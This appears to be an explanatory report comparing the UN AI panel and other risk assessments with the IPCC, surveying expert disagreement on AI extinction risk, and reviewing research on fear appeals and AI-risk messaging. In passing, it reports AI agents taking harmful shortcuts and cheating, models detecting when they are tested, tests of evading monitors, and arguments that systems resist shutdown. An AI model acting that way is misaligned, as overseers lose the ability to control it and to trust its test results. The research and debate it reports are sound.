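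Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accused the panel of treating a company's negligence as unexplained machine behaviour. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended the panel. They argue that OpenAI set the agents up to take harmful shortcuts by giving them a fixed goal, blocking the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing its rules weakly. They want courts to hold companies liable, which would not require settling the argument about extinction. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already complained that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

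The critics are right about some of the panel's language. The panel explained that words like "cheat" were shorthand and implied no humanlike mind, but then wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group. But the panel did address the company's conduct. In its press release, it gave neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. It also pointed out that liability has a limit, because a catastrophe could cost more than any single firm could pay.

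### How they compare with the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The writers, after comments from government nominees | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Pace | Six to seven years per cycle | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly, with briefs on urgent topics |
| Evidence | More than a century of measurements, and tested physics | A few years of tests and incidents, with theory about future systems | The same |
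| Company data | Rarely needed | What developers disclose | What developers disclose |
| Treaty | UN climate convention | None; written for the AI summits | None; informs a yearly UN dialogue |

Speed is the clearest gain from leaving governments out, because no government can remove a sentence from the UN panel's report or delay its publication. But a shorter process allows less checking. Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released its brief on Hugging Face as an "advance unedited version". Even a yearly report can quickly go out of date. In July the panel gave 45 per cent as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. In November Anthropic reported 74 per cent for a model that could use tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

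The lack of company data is a more serious weakness. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide on a mountain in Hawaii without an oil company's permission. AI developers, however, design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore depends largely on what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls "developer goodwill". For its brief, the panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator.

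The two AI bodies also overlap, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between two separate groups. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. At least three more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, contributed to the 2026 safety report, which the panel cites repeatedly. Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the call to prohibit superintelligence. A critic can fairly say that he is helping to endorse his own warning, although he cannot write either body's findings alone.

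Biology has no equivalent body. The treaty that bans biological weapons has a support office with a handful of staff and no scientific panel, and at the end of 2025 its members were still discussing whether to create one. The treaty on chemical weapons, by contrast, has had a scientific advisory board since the 1990s. WHO has expert groups on the origins of new pathogens and on the responsible use of research, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have written about mirror life. But nobody regularly assesses the whole danger from engineered biology for governments, so the biologists who were worried about mirror life had to write their own assessment.

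### How far AI researchers disagree

AI differs most from climate science in how widely its experts disagree. In 1979, Charney's group gave a range for warming in which the highest figure was three times the lowest. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction can differ by more than a hundredfold.

The largest survey to ask about this is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an outcome that bad. Most respondents also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

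These numbers are less reliable than they look. Other respondents were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was higher, at 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, which suggests that many respondents were probably giving a rough feeling instead of a worked-out estimate. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part. They also answered before AI agents could do a day's work on their own, and some have surely changed their minds since.

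More debate does not seem to bring people closer to agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Participants debated for months and had incentives to persuade one another. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

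The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at about 0.12 per cent. Their estimates for very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at about 40 and 30 per cent respectively, so much of their disagreement was about how fast things would happen. The sceptics thought that the world changes slowly and that an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence. Neither group could name many events in the next few years that would change its mind.

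Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. The least worried tended to know least about such ideas. People who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, so this does not prove that sceptics are unconcerned because they have not studied it. Despite the split, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

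Researchers agree more readily on questions other than extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* had 272 experts rank AI risks by the Delphi method, in which people answer, see how the group answered, and answer again. It concluded that many of the risks, which range from fraud to weapons, could be catastrophic.

### What a panel can say when experts disagree

Publishing an average would mislead readers, because the midpoint between 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent, which neither group in the eight-week study believes. The UN panel chose to give no figure. It wrote, in passages that Tucker and colleagues quote, that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues think this only looks neutral and serves to justify concern. The panel's description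 is also accurate, and it would have been stranger to leave out the worried experts.

A panel is more useful to a minister if it divides the question into parts that researchers can test, as Bengio's three conditions for loss of control do, than if it lists opinions. Researchers can measure whether an AI system can evade a monitor or tends to break its instructions, and a sceptic can accept the results without thinking extinction likely. This method requires the panel to keep its definitions fixed, but in 2026 the two bodies used "loss of control" for events of very different severity.

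A panel can also report what nobody has shown. When the UN panel released its July report, Bengio said, according to Xinhua, that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A sceptic could agree with that statement, but science cannot give such a guarantee about many technologies, so the claim needs specific findings to support it. The panel found, for example, that some models can detect when people are testing them, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

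A scientific panel cannot honestly claim to settle how much risk is acceptable. Politicians chose the 2-degree limit on warming after hearing the science. Governments can use the existing reports to justify acting, if they think a 1 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable, or waiting, if they want firmer proof.

### What governments did with the findings

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and define the risks they would consider intolerable. Later summits moved away from the subject. Bengio's team had prepared the first full edition of its report for the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not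 AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading the benefits of AI.

The panel's reports are meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate United Nations forum that opened in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every country can attend, including the 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the main discussions elsewhere. The dialogue does not negotiate binding rules, whereas the IPCC's first report contributed to negotiations for a treaty.

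Safety became a top concern again in the autumn, after the Hugging Face break-in. In September President Trump gathered executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists their promises, which include sharing alerts about serious incidents and allowing outside testing "where appropriate". The promises set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

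Two weeks later, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to the Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's appeal was mostly about funding AI in poorer countries, including shared pools of computer chips.

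The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the panel and the Global Dialogue should be used to agree on common standards for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also quotes him calling the linking of AI to the control of nuclear weapons "a recipe for catastrophe". The panel is not allowed to study that subject under its mandate.

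The panels gave Guterres evidence to cite, but the timing suggests that the break-in did more than the reports to revive official interest. His plan depends on the United States, which voted against the panel and has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

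## What fear does to an audience

Guterres needs governments to act within a year, and elected governments find that easier when voters are worried. Psychologists have long asked whether frightening people makes them act. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school pupils lectures on tooth decay that ranged from mild to gruesome. A week later, the pupils who heard the gruesome lecture had improved their dental habits the least. The finding became famous, although most later research contradicted it.

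### When a threat leads to action and when to denial

Kim Witte, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, developed the extended parallel process model as a single explanation of why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes fail. She introduced it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) and applied it to environmental and technological dangers in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

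In the model, a person who meets a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If either answer is reassuring, the person ignores the message and the process stops. Witte's example is radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials urged about 80 million households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but the public barely responded, because people thought their own homes had less radon than average.

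Someone who feels threatened then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for example by using a condom. Otherwise they try to control their fear by not thinking about the subject, deciding that the warning is overblown, or resenting whoever is trying to frighten them. A larger threat makes people react more strongly, but efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or the fear. When efficacy is middling, a more frightening message helps up to a point, after which the threat suddenly looks insurmountable and people give up.

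Suppose a bus driver reads that a laboratory could one day release an engineered virus far deadlier than COVID-19. She believes that this would be terrible and, having lived through 2020, that it could reach her. The article calls for government inspections of high-risk laboratories, and she thinks they would probably help. But she cannot inspect a laboratory herself, has never written to a politician, and doubts that one letter would change anything. The model predicts that she will turn the page or tell herself that scientists exaggerate to get funding, and that a more vivid account of the symptoms would make both reactions more likely.

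Now suppose the article adds that residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, won extra safeguards for DNA research in the 1970s, and that her own council will vote next month on a new laboratory. The threat is the same, but she can do something about it, so she might go to the council meeting.

Witte's chart of dangers rates DNA technology, radioactive waste and reactor accidents as high in threat and low in efficacy. A warning that AI could cause human extinction would belong with them. She thought officials often made matters worse in such cases by talking only about the threat, even when trying to play it down. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments reassured people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know what would protect the public if one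 happened.

Witte also proposed a formula to predict how people will react. A researcher asks them about threat and efficacy, converts both scores to a common scale, and subtracts:

*discriminating value = standardised efficacy − standardised threat*

A positive value predicts action and a negative one predicts avoidance. In her simplified illustration, a person answers four questions about threat and four about efficacy, each on a scale from 1 to 7. If the threat answers add up to 22 and the efficacy answers add up to 7, subtracting threat from efficacy gives −15. If the efficacy answers add up to 23 instead, the value is +1, and the same frightened person should act.

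The formula standardises each score so that its average is zero, which means roughly half of any audience will usually fall on each side, however frightened or helpless the audience is as a whole. In Witte's two pilot studies, on students and AIDS, the splits were 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. Campaigners can therefore use the formula to compare people within an audience, but not to tell whether a whole audience has passed the point of despair.

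Protest also counts as a failure in the model. Witte lists angry protests by a reactor's neighbours, alongside denial, as a way of controlling fear. This makes sense for a risk manager who wants people to follow safety advice, but a campaigner who wants stricter rules may welcome it when people "lash out at those perceived as producing the threat".

### What health researchers found

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 248 samples, with 27,372 people in all. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. Across attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, those who received the frightening message scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations closer to the recommended position. About 61 per cent of them scored above the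 comparison group's average, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the messages had no effect.

The average hides some useful differences.

| Type of message | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 |
| Includes no such statement | 0.21 |
| Recommends a single act, such as a vaccination | 0.43 |
| Recommends a repeated act, such as exercise | 0.21 |

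Messages that included a remedy had twice the effect of those that didn't, which supports Witte. But messages without a remedy still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people reliably backfired. Messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that made them feel good about themselves, such as tanning, came closest to backfiring, but their average effect of −0.11 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers also found no difference between very frightening and moderately frightening messages across 21 samples. On this evidence, Janis and Feshbach's gruesome lecture was probably unnecessary, but less of a mistake than it seemed.

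The figure for messages without a remedy may not apply to warnings about engineered viruses or uncontrollable AI, because few people already have a remedy in mind for these. A smoker who hears that smoking kills already knows what to do, so the message can leave out the remedy without leaving the smoker helpless. The table also compares different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. When researchers later pooled results on behaviour, telling people they could carry out the response made no detectable difference.

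Health researchers still disagree about whether frightening messages work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours such messages, while some psychologists say they work only in very rare cases. The disagreement persists partly because researchers seldom measure what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found generally good effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one article measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw one without the frightening content.

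### Why a vaccination is an easier case

Of the 248 samples in the meta-analysis, 202 concerned health and only 13 concerned the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice as large. More than half of all the samples consisted of university students.

There are also reasons to expect fear to work differently when the danger is collective. A tetanus jab protects a woman whatever her neighbours do. If she gives up flying to protect the climate, she makes the whole sacrifice herself and will never notice the benefit, which depends on what millions of other people do. She may sensibly conclude that her effort is futile, or that she can leave the job to them. The action that would help most is usually political and has to continue for years, whereas frightening messages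 worked best when they recommended a single act. Many Americans also take a warning about climate change as a sign of which political side the speaker is on, which they wouldn't do with a warning about tooth decay.

Campaigners often try to avoid this problem by giving people something small to do. The carbon footprint calculator, which BP promoted, is a popular example. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a 2025 comparison of many strategies, reports that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour. Like recycling, checking a footprint is easy but does little to reduce fossil fuel use.

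### Two early climate studies

Critics of alarm have cited Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole's paper *"Fear Won't Do It"* since it appeared in 2009. The researchers showed small groups of people in Britain pictures connected with climate change and studied their responses through interviews and sorting exercises. Dramatic pictures of disaster made the issue seem important but left people feeling unable to do anything about it. Pictures of household remedies had roughly the opposite effect. This is what Witte's model would predict. But the researchers recorded only what people said about the pictures, not whether they later did more or less about the climate, so the study could not establish the claim in its title.

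Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) proposed a different reason why alarm might fail. Many people believe that the world is basically just and people get what they deserve. A forecast in which innocent children suffer for their parents' emissions contradicts that belief, and rejecting the forecast may be less painful than giving up the belief. Feinberg and Willer measured how strongly 97 students held this belief and later gave them an article on warming. Every version began with the same facts, but some ended in devastation and others in possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about warming after reading a version that ended in devastation. In a second experiment, with 45 people, they used a word exercise to bring justice to mind before showing alarming videos, and got a similar result.

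The explanation is ingenious, but the samples were tiny for this kind of claim. Showing that a belief changes the effect of a message takes far more people than estimating a simple average.

### One gloomy message, four different results

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, the 63-country experiment in which gloomy messages had mixed results. It was a megastudy, a single experiment that compares many messages with the same control group. The team analysed answers from 59,440 people. Each person either received one of 11 messages or exercises, which the researchers had chosen from experts' proposals, or joined the control group and read an unrelated literary passage. One of the 11 was a deliberately gloomy account of the consequences of climate change.

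The researchers then asked how far people believed in climate change, whether they supported policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. They also measured how many pages of a dull task people would complete to have real trees planted. Each page held 60 numbers, and people had to tick every one with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

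| Outcome | Most effective message | Gain over control | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel close in time and place | 2.3% | No clear fall on average |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a child of the future | 2.6% | No clear fall on average; a fall among doubters |
| Willingness to share | The gloomy message | 12.1% | The largest gain |
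| Trees planted | None | None | An apparent fall |

The gloomy message increased sharing even among people who doubted climate change, but it made doubters and the undecided less supportive of climate policy. Whether it looks like a success or a mistake depends on whether one judges it by sharing or by tree planting.

The fall in tree planting may be due to the time the messages took rather than to despair. The messages that seemed to reduce planting were also the ones that took longest, and people who had already spent several minutes on an exercise may not have wanted to search for numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues allowed for the time each message took, they found that five of the other messages increased planting, though some of the negative effects remained. Three messages that were not designed to be gloomy had also reduced planting. The team asked academics to predict the results,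 and their predictions for tree planting were no more accurate than simply assuming that no message would work.

The results count against a general version of Feinberg and Willer's claim, since gloomy messages did not clearly reduce belief overall. The original 2011 claim was about people who believe in a just world. It is still unconfirmed, but these results do not refute it, because Vlasceanu's team grouped people by their initial belief in climate change instead.

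One of the British teams in the project also asked its 418 participants how strongly they felt ten emotions at that moment. People who reported more fear tended to support climate policy more, and people who reported more dread tended to support it less. Neither feeling predicted how many trees they planted. These correlations don't establish that a little fear motivates people and too much paralyses them. The question was about people's feelings in general and came after the rest of the survey. Fear and dread also overlap so much that a statistical model containing both can easily give them opposite signs by chance.

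### Two tests on Americans

Researchers have since tested climate messages on large American samples, focusing more on political action and money. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 people. The journal accepted the plan before seeing any results, so the team could not quietly drop disappointing ones. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

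Voelkel and colleagues, including Feinberg and Willer, had earlier repeated tests of three much-cited strategies in five studies with 3,216 people. They found only limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone, which is a good reason to be wary of small early experiments on climate messages, whichever side their results support.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects from encouraging collective action. Its 31,324 American participants each did one of 17 exercises, most of them four or five minutes long, or watched a video about tying knots as a control. The most consistently effective exercise described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in winning climate legislation. It also told people that taking part would make them happier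 and connect them with others, and asked them to write about such experiences. It raised public advocacy, which included signing up for newsletters and promising to attend marches, by 10 percentage points. It raised political advocacy, which included petitions and letters to representatives, by 6 points. Follow-up studies suggested that most of the effect came from the belief that people can achieve something together, but that the emotional part added to it.

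Another of the 17 exercises came close to what Witte's model suggests. It described rising seas, stronger hurricanes and failing food supplies, pointed out that the poor would suffer most, and offered solutions. It did less well than the cheerful account of successful campaigns. This is the most direct evidence here against opening with a threat, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because the two exercises differed in many other ways and the researchers did not test the same campaign stories with a frightening introduction.

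Some gentle messages failed as well. An exercise on the side benefits of climate action, such as jobs and cleaner air, did no better than the control condition about knots. This casts some doubt on the advice biologists gave the Johns Hopkins researchers to stress everyday benefits. An appeal to Americans' shared guilt for past emissions also had no effect. The message that worked best with Republicans asked people to keep America's natural treasures pure and sacred. It raised their financial advocacy, which combined donations with promises to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels, by 7 points.

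That appeal to purity also increased actual donations across the whole sample, by about 7 per cent of the maximum people could give. This seems to conflict with Voelkel's result. The results may differ because Goldwert and colleagues provided the money and had people read and write for several minutes, while Voelkel's team tested short messages. Until somebody repeats both designs side by side, it would be rash to promise a charity that the right words will raise money.

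Promising to act takes even less effort. In Goldwert's control group, which saw only material about knots, 65 per cent of people committed to attending a climate march, but only 16 per cent reported sharing a video about climate change. The typical size of climate marches makes it doubtful that so many would attend. Since part of the 10-point gain consists of such promises, the real gain in action is probably smaller.

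### Hope, sadness and the scientific consensus

People may need both fear and hope, but *Emotional responses to climate change information and their effects on policy support* (2023), an experiment at George Mason University in Virginia, suggests that it can be hard to give them both. The researchers showed each of 3,023 Americans either no video or one of four short videos, on the causes of climate change, the scientific consensus, the impacts or the solutions.

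Sadness and hope were both associated with more support for climate policy. The video on impacts increased sadness but reduced hope, while the video on solutions increased hope and reduced every other emotion, including anger and fear. A speaker who describes a disaster and then explains how to prevent it may therefore undo some of the effect of describing it. The comparison is flawed, however, because the researchers asked viewers how they had felt during the video but asked the control group how they felt when they thought about climate change. People might give milder answers to the first question whatever the video contained.

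The consensus video takes a popular approach that avoids frightening people. Supporters of this approach think that people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree will accept the science, then worry about climate change, and finally support action. The video said that 97 per cent of climate scientists believe humans are causing climate change. Viewers afterwards put the figure at 69 per cent on average, compared with 63 per cent in the control group. Most viewers had apparently heard the figure but did not fully believe it. The video increased none of the five emotions the researchers measured, and it reduced hope.

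Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested messages about the scientific consensus on climate change with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The messages considerably raised people's estimates of scientific agreement, but only slightly raised their belief in climate change and their worry about it, and did not directly increase their support for public action. Adding that most climate scientists consider climate change a crisis made the messages neither more nor less effective. In the data from Vlasceanu's project, Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues (2024) found that a consensus message worked only on liberals.

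A consensus message therefore corrects a factual mistake more reliably than it builds support for a policy. Nobody could honestly write such a message about the risk of extinction from AI, because the experts disagree.

### How both sides can be right

People who say that fear works and people who say that it backfires are often talking about different outcomes. Fear is effective at getting attention and making people want to tell others about a threat. The evidence that it changes attitudes is fairly good for health and weaker for climate change. There is little evidence that it makes people put much effort into addressing a collective problem, and some evidence that it makes them do less.

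People who disagree about alarm may have different audiences in mind. An activist who posts a frightening chart mostly reaches people who already agree, and they share it. Among people who doubt the problem, the same chart may reduce support for the policies the activist wants, and the activist is unlikely to hear about it.

The claim that fear "backfires" can mean two things. A frightening message may leave people less willing to act than if they had heard nothing, which is rare in the experiments, or it may do less good than a calmer message, which is much more common. Goldwert's threatening message was a poor choice compared with the best alternative, even if it was better than no message. A scientist deciding whether to mention a danger at all should care whether the warning would be worse than silence, while a campaigner with one advertisement to place should care whether a calmer one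 would do more good.

The advice to attach a remedy survives all of this better than any rule about how frightening to be. It has support from the health experiments and from Goldwert's most successful exercise. The remedy in that exercise was also of a particular kind. People heard about others who had acted together and won, which told them more than a list of things they could do at home. Climate campaigners have real victories to describe. Campaigners on AI and engineered biology have fewer, and an invented or inflated one would be its own kind of exaggeration. (Researchers have begun to test messages about AI directly, so campaigners need not rely on these comparisons alone.)

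### What one message cannot show

Almost everyone in these experiments saw a message once and answered questions within minutes. Goldwert's team surveyed participants again after two weeks and found no remaining difference between any of the groups and the control. Only about a quarter of the participants replied, so the follow-up could have missed a modest effect. The effect could equally have vanished, so it isn't safe to assume that a 10-point gain in the first 15 minutes will still be there the following month.

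Outside the laboratory, people hear about climate change hundreds of times, from sources that contradict one another. Repetition might turn a small effect into a large one, or it might make people numb. The experiments also paid participants for their attention, whereas ordinary readers can scroll past. A frightening headline may be useful because it stops them, even if it persuades them no better once they have stopped. Willingness to share also matters more in real life, because each person who shares a message may bring it to others who would never have seen it. Experiments that measure isolated individuals don't capture this spread.

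Averages can also miss the people who matter most to a political movement. If a warning slightly discourages a thousand readers and turns one into a lifelong organiser, a megastudy will show a small negative effect. Greta Thunberg has said that learning about climate change as a child made her so depressed that she stopped eating. Any of these experiments would have counted the message as a serious failure if it had measured her response then, years before she began her school strikes.

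## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Climate researchers have tested their messages on tens of thousands of people. Research on messages about AI is newer and less rigorous. Campaigners and communications firms ran much of it, often without a control group, and the results seem to contradict each other. In one test, Americans ranked warnings of human extinction as the least likely to make them act. In others, people who read or heard such warnings became more worried, and some wanted more regulation.

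### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

The case against talking about extinction rests largely on a test reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). All four researchers work in advocacy or communications: two at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want to know how to win public support for rules that would reduce it.

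An October 2025 study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

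Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. That theme is the closest these tests come to engineered biology, but the result provides little evidence of how a warning about mirror life or a laboratory escape would do.

Forcing people to choose stops them from calling every message important, but it only ranks the 18 messages and doesn't show how many, if any, would prompt people to make a phone call. The team's own focus groups also cast doubt on the top-ranked message. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

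Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction do badly. According to terror management theory, people avoid reminders of their own death and cling harder to their existing beliefs when reminded of it. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of accelerating AI progress feel unrealistic. Finally, they engage most with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

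The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence for these explanations in the case of AI, and some of their results fit them poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. When focus groups discussed children, they kept returning to two American teenagers who had killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots, so death did not put them off the subject. The personal relevance explanation fits better, but people over 65, most of whom have retired, were among those who responded most strongly to messages about jobs. The test did not measure how well people understand exponential growth. People may simply find it easier to believe that AI will take jobs than that it will kill everyone.

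### Do warnings of extinction change beliefs?

Extinction messages look more successful when researchers ask people what they believe. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a March 2023 study by the Dutch campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, tested news articles and videos about the danger on 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos worked better than articles, and women changed their estimates more than men.

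The group also asked people to name events that could end humanity, both before and after they read an article or watched a video. Depending on the article or video, between 26 and 64 per cent named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. This is unsurprising, since they had just read or watched something about AI. The researchers had no control group and did not check whether the effect lasted.

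Noah Wilson got a similar result from a pilot study of 100 people, described in *Effective AI Outreach*. After reading a three-minute article explaining superintelligence, 52 per cent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The participants were judging their own change of mind, and they could easily guess which answer the researcher hoped for.

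At a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered a survey before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

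The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk, and his audience was not typical. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed with the 22-word statement of 2023, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a poll that year.

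Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These groups are tiny, but it makes sense that a message would have more effect on people who have heard less about the subject.

Written arguments had much less effect in an informal poll of about 570 Americans in 2024, 500 of whom took part in the main round. Two writers who had compiled a list of arguments for AI risk asked each person how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and the rest did not change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. People usually hear counterarguments outside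 a survey, and an earlier round had printed them under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the bottom for raising people's estimates of the danger, but third from the top for how compelling people found it. So people can find a message compelling without becoming more worried. This is a reason for caution about Trippenbach's ranking too, since it also depends on people's judgements of which messages are strong.

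A longer and grimmer text had a clearer effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave some Americans a packet of excerpts from three articles about severe dangers, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Only 97 of the experiment's 815 participants read this packet. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The experiment found no clear change in their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the danger that most concerns campaigners.

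The study of these 97 people had no control group, which matters most for the result on safety testing. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so some of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the questions. If the loss is real, it is awkward for campaigners, because safety testing is one of the main remedies they propose and frightened people are less likely to act if they doubt the remedy.

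### Human-like words

The other 718 people in Hou's experiment read neutral explanations of chatbots or of the software that recommends films and products. About half read versions that described the systems in human terms, for example as thinking and making decisions, and the rest read versions that did not. On 12 of 13 measures the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two groups, and on the other it was inconclusive. Some critics of the UN panel's brief on AI agents objected to such language. Reading a single text that uses it probably does little to change anyone's view of AI, though reading such texts for years might.

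Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) did find an effect of wording in Germany. They gave 862 people a news-style article about AI, and both machine-like wording and an emphasis on progress rather than risk increased trust in it. In a second experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot, and the emphasis on progress increased trust only indirectly, by reducing fear. Hou's team did not measure trust, so both results can be right. Neither German experiment tested a warning of catastrophe.

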